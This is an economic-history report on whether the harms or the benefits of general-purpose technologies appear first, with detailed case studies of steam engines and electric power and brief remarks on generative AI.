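# Do the harms of general-purpose technologies surface faster than their benefits?

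## The question and how the lags are measured

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Steam engines, electric power and computers are the usual examples. All three made their users richer and caused harms, a few within minutes and others over decades.

Whether harms or benefits surface first matters in practice. If harms surface first, a government that monitors a technology from its first sale will find evidence of them. If benefits surface first, factories and households will already depend on the technology by the time anyone can demonstrate the harm, and any restriction will be expensive. This is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to steer when its effects are least known. Eight cases bear on the question: steam engines,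 electric power, asbestos, leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans), computers, social media, and generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request).

### Two intuitions

A single user can cause harm with an unmodified product. In early 2026 people used Grok, the image generator on the social platform X, to make sexualised and violent pictures of real people who had not consented. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a paper on cybercriminals' use of generative AI, describes this harm as available "out of the box" and contrasts it with harm that takes skilled people and a lot of adaptation. This limits the argument that harms surface faster than benefits, because damage that requires a specialist to rebuild the tool also takes time to adopt and may come no sooner than the benefits do.

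Protection can also lag behind attack. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving cyber defenders earlier access to AI. It warns that defenders often adopt new tools later than attackers, and that software flaws stay open in the meantime.

Large gains, however, usually come only after people reorganize their work. David and Wright (1999) recount in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that American manufacturers at first often just added electric motors to plants designed for steam and water power. The bigger savings came once firms put up new single-storey buildings and gave each machine its own motor. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), the National Academies likewise report large gains from AI on certain tasks but a minimal effect on the whole economy so far. They expect the full effect only after investment in skills, processes and business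 models. Bughin and van Zeebroeck (2018), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI*, describe the harm-first view as "short-term pain before long-term gains".

The view is popular with the public too. Calestous Juma, who studied 600 years of disputes over new technology, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016) that opposition is greatest when the public perceives near risks and distant benefits. This is evidence about what people fear. Those fears may also bias the historical record, because frightened people complain early and their complaints are recorded.

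Benefits may instead surface first. A factory owner buys a machine expecting it to cut costs soon, so a technology that spreads at all has probably rewarded someone early. The damage may take decades and fall on people who never bought anything. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of fourteen histories of hazards, contrasts cholera, which struck within hours of exposure, with asbestos and most of its other cases, where the harm took decades to appear. It points out that the impacts may lie far in the future while the real or perceived costs of averting them are large and immediate. Diffuse damage is also hard to detect, because no single doctor can see a small rise in a common disease unless somebody collects statistics on enough people.

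Even so, buyers do not always benefit quickly. Juma's own examples include early American tractors, which offered little advantage over horses, and Motorola's first mobile phone, from 1983, which cost $4,000 and took ten hours to charge for half an hour of talk.

The intuitions that harms come first and that benefits come first can both be true, because they rest on different comparisons. The first compares what one careless or malicious user can do with what a whole economy can gain, while the second compares one buyer's profit with damage across a population. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that benefits and risks both arise when people deploy a technology, rather than when they invent it. If they are right, neither inherently comes first, and the order depends on how many users and how much reorganisation each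 effect needs.

### Which technologies pass the test

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the concept of general-purpose technologies into growth theory with a paper circulated in 1992 and published in 1995. Their criteria are pervasiveness (the technology spreads to most sectors), improvement over time, and the spawning of innovation. The last criterion is the distinctive one. When the core technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive, and the resulting inventions magnify the original gain.

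Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw proposed a rival set of criteria for general-purpose technologies in 1998: wide scope for improvement, a broad range of uses, potential use in many products and processes, and strong complementarities with other technologies. The technologies that met their criteria ranged from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and included the factory system. David and Wright worried that the concept was "getting out of hand", since history may be too short for so many separate revolutions.

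The same three economists later tightened the test. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, name six characteristics:

- The technology develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies.
- It enables many later inventions that would be impossible or uneconomic without it.
- Some of those inventions transform social, political and economic life.
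- It has no close substitutes.
- It has a wide array of applications.
- It starts out crude and grows more complex.

They deliberately leave productivity off the list. They argue that lasers meet all six conditions yet caused no great upheaval in the economy, because lasers fitted into existing structures. The omission matters for comparing dates because, if the definition required a surge in productivity, every general-purpose technology would automatically have a large benefit, and nobody could ask when, or whether, it arrived.

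Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs fail this test. They are single products that spread with buildings, engines and refrigeration. When governments restricted them, builders, refiners and refrigerator makers switched to substitutes, and the buildings, engines and refrigerators remained. Electricity has no such substitute. Bekar and colleagues imagine an economy without it, in which semaphore and fast mail might replace the telephone but nothing could replace the internet. The three products are closer to the light bulb. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of an invention that raises productivity growth only until the market is full.

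Social media is better described as something that computers and the internet made possible than as a general-purpose technology itself, and Bekar and colleagues treat it that way. The evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology is still early. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) call it "suggestive" in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a revised version of the light-bulb paper. The OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* concludes that the technology appears to meet the criteria.

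The three failed candidates are still informative. A broad technology does much of its damage through the materials and fuels used with it, and a history of the car engine that ignored lead would leave out one of the engine's worst effects. The delay between breathing in a fibre and falling ill is also biological, so it does not depend on how many industries use the fibre.

Inferences from single products to general-purpose technologies are weak in other ways. A government can ban a substance and let industry find a substitute, but it can only restrict particular uses of electricity or computing, so the time it takes to act may differ. Single products also have little visible effect on national productivity figures, so one of the dates used to measure benefits is unavailable for them.

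Selection is the more serious problem. The European Environment Agency's cases were all "false negatives", hazards that governments had once regarded as harmless, so they cannot show that people usually overlook harm. The agency asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 sequel, then reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and accepted four as false alarms: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the rest were real risks, and for another third the science was unsettled. Four is a minimum, because they counted a case only if a government had acted and scientists had at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent, on a scale that the UN's climate panel uses) that the danger did not exist.

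The list of general-purpose technologies has the opposite bias, because a technology gets onto it by succeeding. According to Bekar and colleagues, hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential to become one, but engineers could not make them efficient enough to spread. Any comparison restricted to successful technologies will find that benefits always come eventually.

### What "surface" can mean

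Saying that a harm has surfaced can mean that a scientist has predicted it, that it has injured somebody, or that most experts agree it is happening. For a benefit, it can mean anything from one satisfied customer to a change in the trend of the national accounts. This report uses seven milestones to distinguish these meanings.

| Milestone | What counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| *Benefit:* first private gain | A buyer saves money or time, or gets something of value, in ordinary use | Early models may barely beat what they replace |
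| *Benefit:* use by half of potential users | Half of the people or firms that could use the technology do so | The answer depends on who counts as a potential user, and on how often they must use it |
| *Benefit:* visible rise in aggregate productivity | Output grows faster relative to inputs, and economists trace the change to the technology | Other causes act at the same time |
| *Harm:* first credible warning | A person with relevant knowledge gives specific grounds for expecting the harm | Hindsight makes lucky guesses look like foresight |
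| *Harm:* first documented injury | A record ties a particular injury to the technology | Some places and periods kept few records |
| *Harm:* accepted population-level evidence | Most experts agree that the technology damages a population | Interested parties may dispute the evidence for years |
| *Harm:* first binding restriction | A law or regulation limits the harmful use | Countries act at different times |

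Where the data allow, the productivity milestone uses total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Measured productivity can stay flat for years while firms invest heavily, a pattern known as the productivity paradox. This happens partly because statisticians do not count spending on reorganisation and skills as investment. Economists call this distortion the productivity J-curve.

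The half-of-users milestone is less firm than it looks, because a date for it means little unless the population and the kind of use are specified. Baily and colleagues report that about 17 per cent of American firms used AI in March 2026 by the Census Bureau's count, while the consultancy McKinsey had put the figure at 88 per cent the previous November. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample, which contains few large corporations, whereas McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from them. Frequency of use matters as much as the population surveyed. In a Gallup poll from the end of 2025, half of American workers had used AI at work, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

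Similarly, a warning about one harm does not count as foresight of another. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that chatbots' effects on some users' mental health had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened.

Hansen and Tickner's threshold for accepted evidence is high confidence, and it applies to findings of safety as well as findings of harm, so a lack of proof of harm is little evidence of safety. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which requires strong evidence before it classifies a substance as probably not carcinogenic, had put only one substance in that category. A missing date in the harm record therefore means "unknown", and several dates are missing for the youngest technologies.

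### The three lags

The detection lag runs from a technology's first wide use to evidence of harm that most experts accept. The action lag runs from that evidence to a binding restriction, and the unwinding lag runs from the restriction until the damage stops growing or somebody repairs it.

The starting point of a lag is hard to date precisely. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no obvious moment of change between. Lags are therefore measured from first wide use, meaning the time when ordinary buyers, beyond the inventor's trial customers, take up the technology in at least one country or industry. Sometimes this can be dated only to a decade.

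How quickly harm follows its cause affects all three lags. Acute harm appears within hours or days and is easy to trace, while latent harm appears years after exposure, or only in population statistics. Latent harm therefore lengthens the detection lag. It also lengthens the unwinding lag, because people whose exposure ended with a ban can fall ill long afterward.

An action lag can be negative. In September 1854 the London physician John Snow recommended removing the handle of the Broad Street water pump. Nearly all the local cholera victims he had investigated had drunk from the pump. The authorities removed the handle the next day. The Royal College of Physicians had already rejected his theory that contaminated water spread the disease, and Robert Koch did not announce his discovery of the bacterium until 1884. Snow had two advantages that later cases often lack: victims fell ill within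 hours, and the remedy was free and caused only some inconvenience.

### An invented example

Suppose a firm starts selling a new kind of motor in 1900. Its first customer saves on fuel in 1901. In 1903 a doctor reports that the motor's fumes have scarred a worker's lungs. Ordinary factories begin buying the motor in 1910, and half of them have it by 1925. By 1930 most doctors accept that the fumes cause lung disease across the trade. National productivity picks up in 1935, parliament bans the fume-producing insulation in 1940, and the number of sick workers stops growing in 1960. The detection lag is 20 years (1910 to 1930), the action lag is 10 (1930 to 1940) and the unwinding lag is 20 (1940 to 1960).

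One historian compares the first injury (1903) with the rise in national productivity (1935) and concludes that harm came 32 years before the benefit. Another compares the first customer's savings (1901) with the accepted proof of disease (1930) and concludes that harm came 29 years after the benefit. Both have their dates right, but each compares an event in one person's life with an event in a whole population. When the scales match, the gaps are smaller and run in opposite directions. The first saving came two years before the first injury, while the proof of disease came five years before the rise in productivity.

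## Steam engines

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and the first two went to work in 1776 at a colliery and an ironworks in the English Midlands. Mine owners had pumped water with Thomas Newcomen's engine since 1712, but it burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, compared with 12.5 for Watt's. Watt's firm charged many customers a third of the value of the coal they saved, so its accounts recorded the private gain almost as it happened. Steam is the oldest general-purpose technology whose benefits economists have measured well. Its harms are also inherent to it, since nobody could run a steam engine without a fire and a pressurised boiler, whereas car engines could run without leaded petrol.

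### Eighty years to a national gain

The national economy took far longer to benefit. In *Steam as a general purpose technology*, Crafts (2004) measured the delay with growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. Steam can add to growth by giving each worker more power to use, which Crafts measured by multiplying the growth in steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income that came from steam engines. Steam can also add to growth by getting cheaper, which he measured by the resources saved as a percentage of GDP.

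His figures for 1870 to 1910 show how this works. Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year and engines earned 2.2 per cent of national income, which gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. The annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. On 9.7 million horsepower that is a saving of 1.84 per cent of GDP, or about 0.05 points a year when spread over forty years. Stationary engines, the kind that drove mills and pumps, therefore added 0.14 points. Adding railways and steamships, Crafts arrived at these contributions to the growth of British output per worker, in percentage points a year:

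| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | trivial | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | trivial | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam contributed most to productivity growth between 1850 and 1870. Crafts puts the delay after Watt's engine at about 80 years, twice as long as for electricity in America. Even at its peak, steam added less than the 0.68 percentage points a year that computing and telecoms equipment added in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

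Steam's benefits came slowly mainly because Watt's engines worked at low pressure and used a lot of coal. Steam power cost a Manchester mill about as much in the late 1830s as it had in 1800. Water wheels stayed competitive, and in 1830 they and steam engines each supplied Britain with 165,000 horsepower. Higher-pressure steam needed far less coal but stronger boilers, and textile mills could not use it profitably until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Physicists only worked out why high pressure saved fuel around 1850. As late as 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms had hardly any.

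Crafts left out spillovers, the gains in other industries that steam made possible but engine makers were not paid for. He argues that these were negligible before 1850, because inventors first developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power, and probably larger afterwards. If so, including them would strengthen the case for the late date. A newer objection comes from Bottomley (2025), *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, which compiles a census of power installations in Suffolk, a farming county, and argues that businesses outside cotton and mining adopted steam more widely than historians had thought. This could mean that half of potential users had an engine earlier than estimated. It would probably change the productivity date less, because doubling steam's share of income in 1800–30 would only raise its contribution from 0.02 points to about 0.04.

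### Boiler explosions

High-pressure steam killed people long before it became profitable in cotton mills. James Watt had opposed it as dangerous, though he also had a commercial interest in low-pressure engines. In 1803 a boiler designed by Richard Trevithick, a Cornish pioneer of high-pressure steam, burst at Greenwich and killed at least three men. The explosion came a few years after his first high-pressure engines and about forty years before the Lancashire boiler.

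The best statistics come from American steamboats. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, matched records of explosions on the Mississippi and its tributaries with estimates of the miles that passengers and crew travelled. Their figures imply 4 explosions and 30 deaths in 1825, and 16 explosions and 256 deaths in 1850. Travel grew about thirtyfold over that period, so deaths per mile fell by roughly three-quarters and explosions per mile by almost nine-tenths. But the public reacted to individual disasters, and the number of those rose every decade.

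At first nobody understood why boilers burst. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. Its team experimented for five years, sometimes blowing up boilers in a quarry, and disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. But the Institute printed only 500 copies of its report, and few rivermen read it. A second government report, printed in 10,000 copies in 1849, included long extracts from the first.

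Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, a few months after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required an inspection of every boiler twice a year but set no standard for passing. Inspectors' only income from the work was the $5 a visit that the boat's owner paid them, so they had little reason to be strict. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. Even careful inspectors usually just looked at the boiler, which could not show whether it would burst. The law also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Langlois and colleagues found no effect of this law on explosions.

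The 1852 law changed inspectors' incentives by having the government pay them. Once a year they now had to fill each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, which exposed weak metal without an explosion. They also licensed engineers, and every boat had to carry a safety valve locked in a case so that the crew could not tamper with it. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier downward trend to 1860 and found that the actual rate of explosions after 1852 averaged a little over a third of the projected rate.

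That probably overstates the law's effect. Before 1852, steamboats were already adopting better water gauges and pumps that kept boilers filled while the boats were docked, when most explosions happened. The gap between the projected and actual rates also narrowed by 1860. Still, the apparent effect disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1848 or 1850, which is some evidence that the law itself mattered.

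In Britain, private inspectors checked boilers on land. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes an account of a boiler that brought a bobbin factory down on 25 children in a school playground, killing eight. Parliament held inquiries but set up no regular inspection. Instead, in the mid-1850s, manufacturers founded the Manchester Steam Users' Association, which inspected and guaranteed its members' boilers. Its first chief engineer, Longridge, later moved to the Steam Boiler Assurance Company, where, according to the bookseller Elton Engineering Books, he published reports on common defects and the causes of explosions. An insurer loses money when a boiler it covers bursts, so it has a reason to inspect properly that the American inspectors of 1838 lacked.

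Voluntary inspection covered only those who joined. According to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*, explosions killed 617 people in Britain between 1864 and 1874. In April 1877 an MP cited the Association's count of 88 deaths in 1876 and asked for a government inquiry into every explosion, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates. The Association then drafted a bill, which became law in 1882 and provided for inquiries after explosions. Factory owners were not required to have their boilers examined regularly until an act of 1901.

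### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich while workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found figures consistent with this. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen argues that the new technology raised the demand for capital, and with it the rate of profit. Capitalists invested much of their profit, and once there was enough capital to go with the new machines, wages rose along with output.

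Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He corrects Allen's 46 per cent to 39 and argues that economists should divide money wages by the cost of living to measure living standards, but by the prices of what the country produced to measure workers' share of output. The two methods give different results because British exports such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper. Adjusted for the cost of living, wages rose 27 per cent between 1770 and 1840 while output per worker rose 44 per cent, so workers' living standards did lag behind output. Adjusted for output prices, the figures show that labour's share of national income hardly changed, going from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44. Profits did take a growing share, but at the expense of landowners.

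Other researchers doubt the wage data. In *Unreal wages* (2019), the economic historians Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf used payments to workers hired by the year and concluded that series based on day wages understate incomes in this period. Their own series rises 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840. In *Considering the counterfactual* (2023), Crafts and Mills attribute much of the slow wage growth to a surge in population that would have been catastrophic for wages in an earlier century.

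Whichever series is right, steam can hardly have caused the pause. Most of the pause fell before 1830, when steam was adding only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. For handloom weavers, though, the harm came decades before the national gain. Their earnings fell from 276 pence a week in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830, as power looms, some driven by water and some by steam, replaced them. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

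### Coal smoke

In the 1860s a baby born in a large English town could expect to live 33 years, compared with 46.5 in the countryside, according to the Bank of England's *How does technological progress impact work*. Historians have mostly blamed the gap on infection, dirty water and bad food. The effect of smoke was harder to assess because hardly anyone measured air pollution before the mid-twentieth century.

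In *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, Beach and Hanlon (2018) estimated how much coal industry burned in 581 districts of England and Wales in 1851 by multiplying the number of workers in each industry by the coal that industry used per worker. Smoky districts might also have been poorer or more crowded, so Beach and Hanlon compared death rates in places just downwind of big coal-burning districts with those in similar places just upwind. Death rates were higher downwind.

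An increase of one standard deviation in coal use (roughly the typical difference between a district and the average) raised infant mortality by 6 to 8 per cent. Industrial coal explains about a third of the extra mortality in towns. In Manchester, Sheffield and Birmingham it cut life expectancy by more than 5 per cent, according to the Economic History Society's *Effects of Coal-Based Air Pollution on Mortality Rates* (2018). Some of that coal heated furnaces and kilns, so steam engines caused only part of this harm. Smoke also slowed the benefits. *Coal Smoke and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution* (Hanlon, 2016) found that cities whose industries burned more coal added jobs more slowly between 1851 and 1911.

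The diarist John Evelyn blamed London's coal smoke for lung disease in 1661, and in 1853 Parliament ordered the city's factory owners to reduce smoke as a nuisance. But the government did not face death statistics it could not explain away until the London smog of December 1952, which officials at first estimated had killed about 4,000 people. The Clean Air Act followed in 1956.

### Carbon dioxide

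Global warming was the last harm that people recognised, though it had been building up all along. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, argued that the Earth was already warming, partly because people were burning fuel. Both men thought a warmer world would be better. In 1965 scientific advisers to the American president officially warned that the change in climate could be harmful.

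The UN's climate panel concluded in 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on the climate. In 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the recent warming, meaning a probability of at least 66 per cent. That is about the threshold Hansen and Tickner use for accepted evidence. The first binding limits came in 2005, when the European Union capped emissions from its power stations and heavy industry and the Kyoto Protocol took effect. The protocol's limits covered only industrial countries, and the United States never ratified it. Global emissions are higher now than in 2005. Steam engines account for only part of the warming, since people also burn coal, oil and gas for heat and transport, but steam turbines still generate much of the world's electricity.

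### Which came first, and for whom

| Harm | Credible warning | First documented injury | Accepted evidence | First binding restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler explosions | About 1800 | 1803 | By 1836 | 1838 (US) |
| Coal smoke | 1661 | Unknown | 1950s | 1853 (London) |
| Warming | 1965 | Unknown | 1995–2001 | 2005 |

People who bought steam engines saw the benefit before the harm, starting in 1776, while steamboat passengers met both at once. The productivity gain for the country as a whole peaked between 1850 and 1870, while smoke was killing infants in the towns. Contemporaries could measure neither effect, and economists estimated both more than a century later. Smoke was doing damage by the time the national benefit arrived, but most experts accepted this only about 120 years after steam overtook water power in the 1830s. They took about 170 years to accept warming.

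The dates of the first restrictions don't show when the harms were brought under control. London's smoke law came a century before the accepted evidence of harm, which makes its action lag negative, yet London still had deadly smog in 1952. The American steamboat law of 1838 came within two years of the Franklin Institute's findings but had no measurable effect. An effective law came fourteen years later, and explosions per mile on the western rivers fell by more than two-thirds between 1852 and 1853.

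## Electric power

Electric light benefited its first buyers almost at once. Thomas Edison's first commercial lighting plant was on the steamship *Columbia*, which ran between San Francisco and Portland, according to *Edisonia* (1904), an exhibition catalogue from AEIC, the trade association of Edison power companies. Skjong, Rødskar and colleagues date the ship's lights to 1880 in *The Marine Vessel's Electrical Power System* (2015). Two years later, Edison began selling electricity to customers in lower Manhattan.

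Small workshops gained next, from electric motors. A steam engine of 5 or 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, while an engine a hundred times larger could run on 1.5 pounds. A small workshop could therefore save money by buying current from a power station with big engines, and no longer had to pay someone to tend a boiler. By 1889 printers and publishers owned more than a quarter of all the motor capacity in American manufacturing, according to Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. Large factories already had efficient engines, so motors saved them little.

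In a 1989 paper and a shorter 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is a generator), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly the rest of the country adopted electricity. In 1899 only 3 per cent of American homes, and 8 per cent of those in towns, had electric light. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for factory machinery. Half of factory power was electric by 1919, and half of homes had electricity by about 1925.

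### Deaths and fires

Electric power caused harm as early as it produced private gains. In 1881 Lemuel Smith, a dock worker in Buffalo, New York, died after touching a generator at a power station. Overhead wires endangered many more people. Companies lit city streets with arc lamps, which ran on thousands of volts, and hung the lamps' wires among telegraph, telephone and fire-alarm lines. When a live wire with worn insulation sagged onto a telegraph wire, the telegraph wire could kill someone several streets away. In October 1889 John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, died this way in Manhattan, and his body hung in the wires above a lunchtime crowd.

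Electrical fires were as easy to trace as shocks. Insurers of New England textile mills counted 23 fires within about six months in 65 mills that had installed electric lights. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' body, drew up wiring rules in 1881, and British electrical engineers published theirs in 1882. Shocks and fires are both acute harms, and they were detected almost immediately. The harm from burning coal in power stations was latent, and it took as long to recognize as the smoke and warming from steam engines.

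Enforcement was slower than detection. New York State passed a law in 1884 that ordered companies in its largest cities to bury their wires by November 1885. Most ignored it. After Feeks died, the mayor ordered the dangerous lines cut, but the lighting companies obtained an injunction, and city crews could not start pulling down wires until December 1889. The action lag was about three years if measured to the law's passage and about eight if measured to its enforcement.

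### The war of the currents

Some of the alarm came from Edison's company, which was selling a competing system. That system used direct current at about 110 volts. A low voltage needs a larger current to deliver the same power, and the power lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so Edison's stations could serve customers only within about a mile. George Westinghouse began selling alternating current in 1886. He sent it through the streets at about 1,000 volts and used transformers to lower the voltage at each building, which let one station serve a far larger area.

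In February 1888 Edison's company published a pamphlet that listed deaths from high-voltage wires and warned the public against its competitors. That summer Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, killed dogs with alternating current in front of an audience at Columbia College. He also helped arrange for New York's first electric chair to use a Westinghouse generator. In 1889 the *New York Sun* published letters from Brown's office showing that Edison's company had been helping him.

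The warnings had some basis, since alternating current at the frequencies power companies use disturbs the heart more readily than direct current at the same voltage. But the main causes of death in the streets were high voltage and poor insulation, and many of the arc-light wires that people feared carried direct current. In 1892 Edison's firm merged with a maker of alternating-current equipment to form General Electric. A year later General Electric offered alternating-current motors to a cotton mill in South Carolina, partly on the grounds that they were safer. Unlike direct-current motors, they produced no sparks that could set fire to the lint in the air.

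This makes it hard to date the first credible warning. Linemen really were dying, and an honest observer could have listed the same deaths as the pamphlet. But a historian who counted warnings in the newspapers of 1888 would partly be counting Edison's publicity.

### Insurers write the rules

The insurers had a steadier interest in safety than either side, since they paid for the fires. They could also enforce their rules without a law, by refusing to cover badly wired buildings. By 1895, though, Americans were working with five different sets of wiring rules. In March 1896 engineers, insurers and manufacturers met in New York to combine them, then sent a draft to about 1,200 people for criticism. The first National Electrical Code followed in 1897, and cities later wrote it into law. William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the wiring at the Chicago world's fair of 1893, opened a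 laboratory in 1894 that tested electrical products for insurers and later became Underwriters Laboratories.

In an opinion piece for CEPA, a Washington think tank, the telecoms policy consultant Brian Williamson argues that regulators of steam and electricity waited until particular uses proved dangerous, and that this patience let the technologies raise productivity. He is right that lawmakers restricted overhead wires and left electricity in general alone. But New York passed its law only two years after Edison connected his first Manhattan customers, and 35 years before factory productivity surged. Safety rules also probably did not delay the surge, because factories had other reasons to be slow.

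### From one shaft to many motors

A steam-powered factory had a single engine, which turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and those to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Belts also ran between floors through holes, which could let fire spread. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were working. Turning them used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a broken shaft could stop the whole building. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineers' reports to reconstruct how electricity replaced this arrangement in three stages.

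At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a cotton mill in Taftville, Connecticut, engineers put electric motors in the basement beside the steam engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but work inside the building went on much as before.

In the 1890s, engineers began dividing machines into groups and giving each group its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about 5,260 feet of shafting. Managers could now stop one department without stopping the others, or run one at night without turning every shaft in the plant. Group drive also removed the need for belt holes in floors and walls. This reduced one fire risk, and many factories got cheaper fire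 insurance as a result, although electricity was adding a different fire risk.

Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of a factory's coal. But fuel for power usually made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so even a 25 per cent saving cut total costs by less than 1 per cent. Coal savings alone therefore gave factory owners little reason to adopt electricity quickly.

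Unit drive, with a motor on each machine, was at first even harder to justify on cost. Machines in a group rarely all run at full load at once, so one shared motor can be fairly small, while separate motors must each meet their own machine's peak. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times the motor capacity. But removing the shafts let owners place machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved straight from one step to the next. Cranes could travel overhead where belts had been, and workers could see better and adjust the speed of their own machines. In 1901 Francis Crocker, an electrical engineer at Columbia University, reported that factories often got 20 to 30 per cent more output from electric driving with the same floor space, machines and workers.

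A building with unit drive did not need a roof strong enough to support heavy shafting, and its owner had no reason to stack floors close to a steam engine. A light, single-storey plant laid out by the flow of work was therefore cheaper to build and faster to work in.

### Why it took until the 1920s

By 1904 most engineers who wrote on the subject expected unit drive to be adopted for nearly all large machines, and one was confident that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. David calls this "technological presbyopia", seeing the distant future clearly but the obstacles nearby poorly.

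One obstacle was that the old factories still worked, and few owners would scrap them. Another was that toolmakers had designed their machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models for unit drive. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer thought it difficult to say in general whether group or unit drive was better. One shoe factory in Maine used electric motors to turn its line shafts until 1962.

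Power was also expensive at first. The real price of electricity fell by 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade, and by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920 (David 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they were buying it from utilities for 57 per cent.

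The largest gain also comes late for an arithmetical reason. Suppose an electrified factory needs 30 per cent fewer inputs than an old one for the same output, and let *s* be the share of output that comes from electrified factories. The average input per unit of output is then 1 − 0.3*s*. Productivity grows fastest when *s* is rising quickly and each saving is large relative to the inputs still in use. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, *s* rises fastest at one half. The inputs still in use keep shrinking after that, so productivity growth peaks slightly later, when *s* is about 54 per cent in this example. David argues that, in general, a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after half of the possible users have adopted it, but he warns that this doesn't prove that any particular technology will bring a surge.

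### The surge

American factories passed the halfway mark around 1919. These figures are from Devine, and both productivity columns are indexes that start at 100 in 1879:

| Year | Electric share of factory power (%) | Steam share (%) | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1 | 78 | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5 | 81 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25 | 65 | 167 | 59 |
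| 1919 | 53 | 39 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78 | 16 | 322 | 75 |

Manufacturing output rose by 64 per cent between 1919 and 1929, while hours worked fell by 5 per cent and capital grew by 8 per cent. Because the changes in labour and capital roughly offset each other, nearly all the extra output counts as growth in total factor productivity, at about 5 per cent a year. David and Wright estimate that this growth was less than 1 per cent a year for roughly three decades before the war and more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s.

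A few booming industries, such as cars, could have produced an average like that on their own. To check, David and Wright used the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between "yeast" growth, which rises everywhere at once, and "mushroom" growth, which pops up in scattered places. They found the yeast pattern, with productivity growth speeding up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries between 1909–19 and 1919–29. The exception was transport equipment, which includes cars, and only because its productivity had already grown exceptionally fast in the earlier decade.

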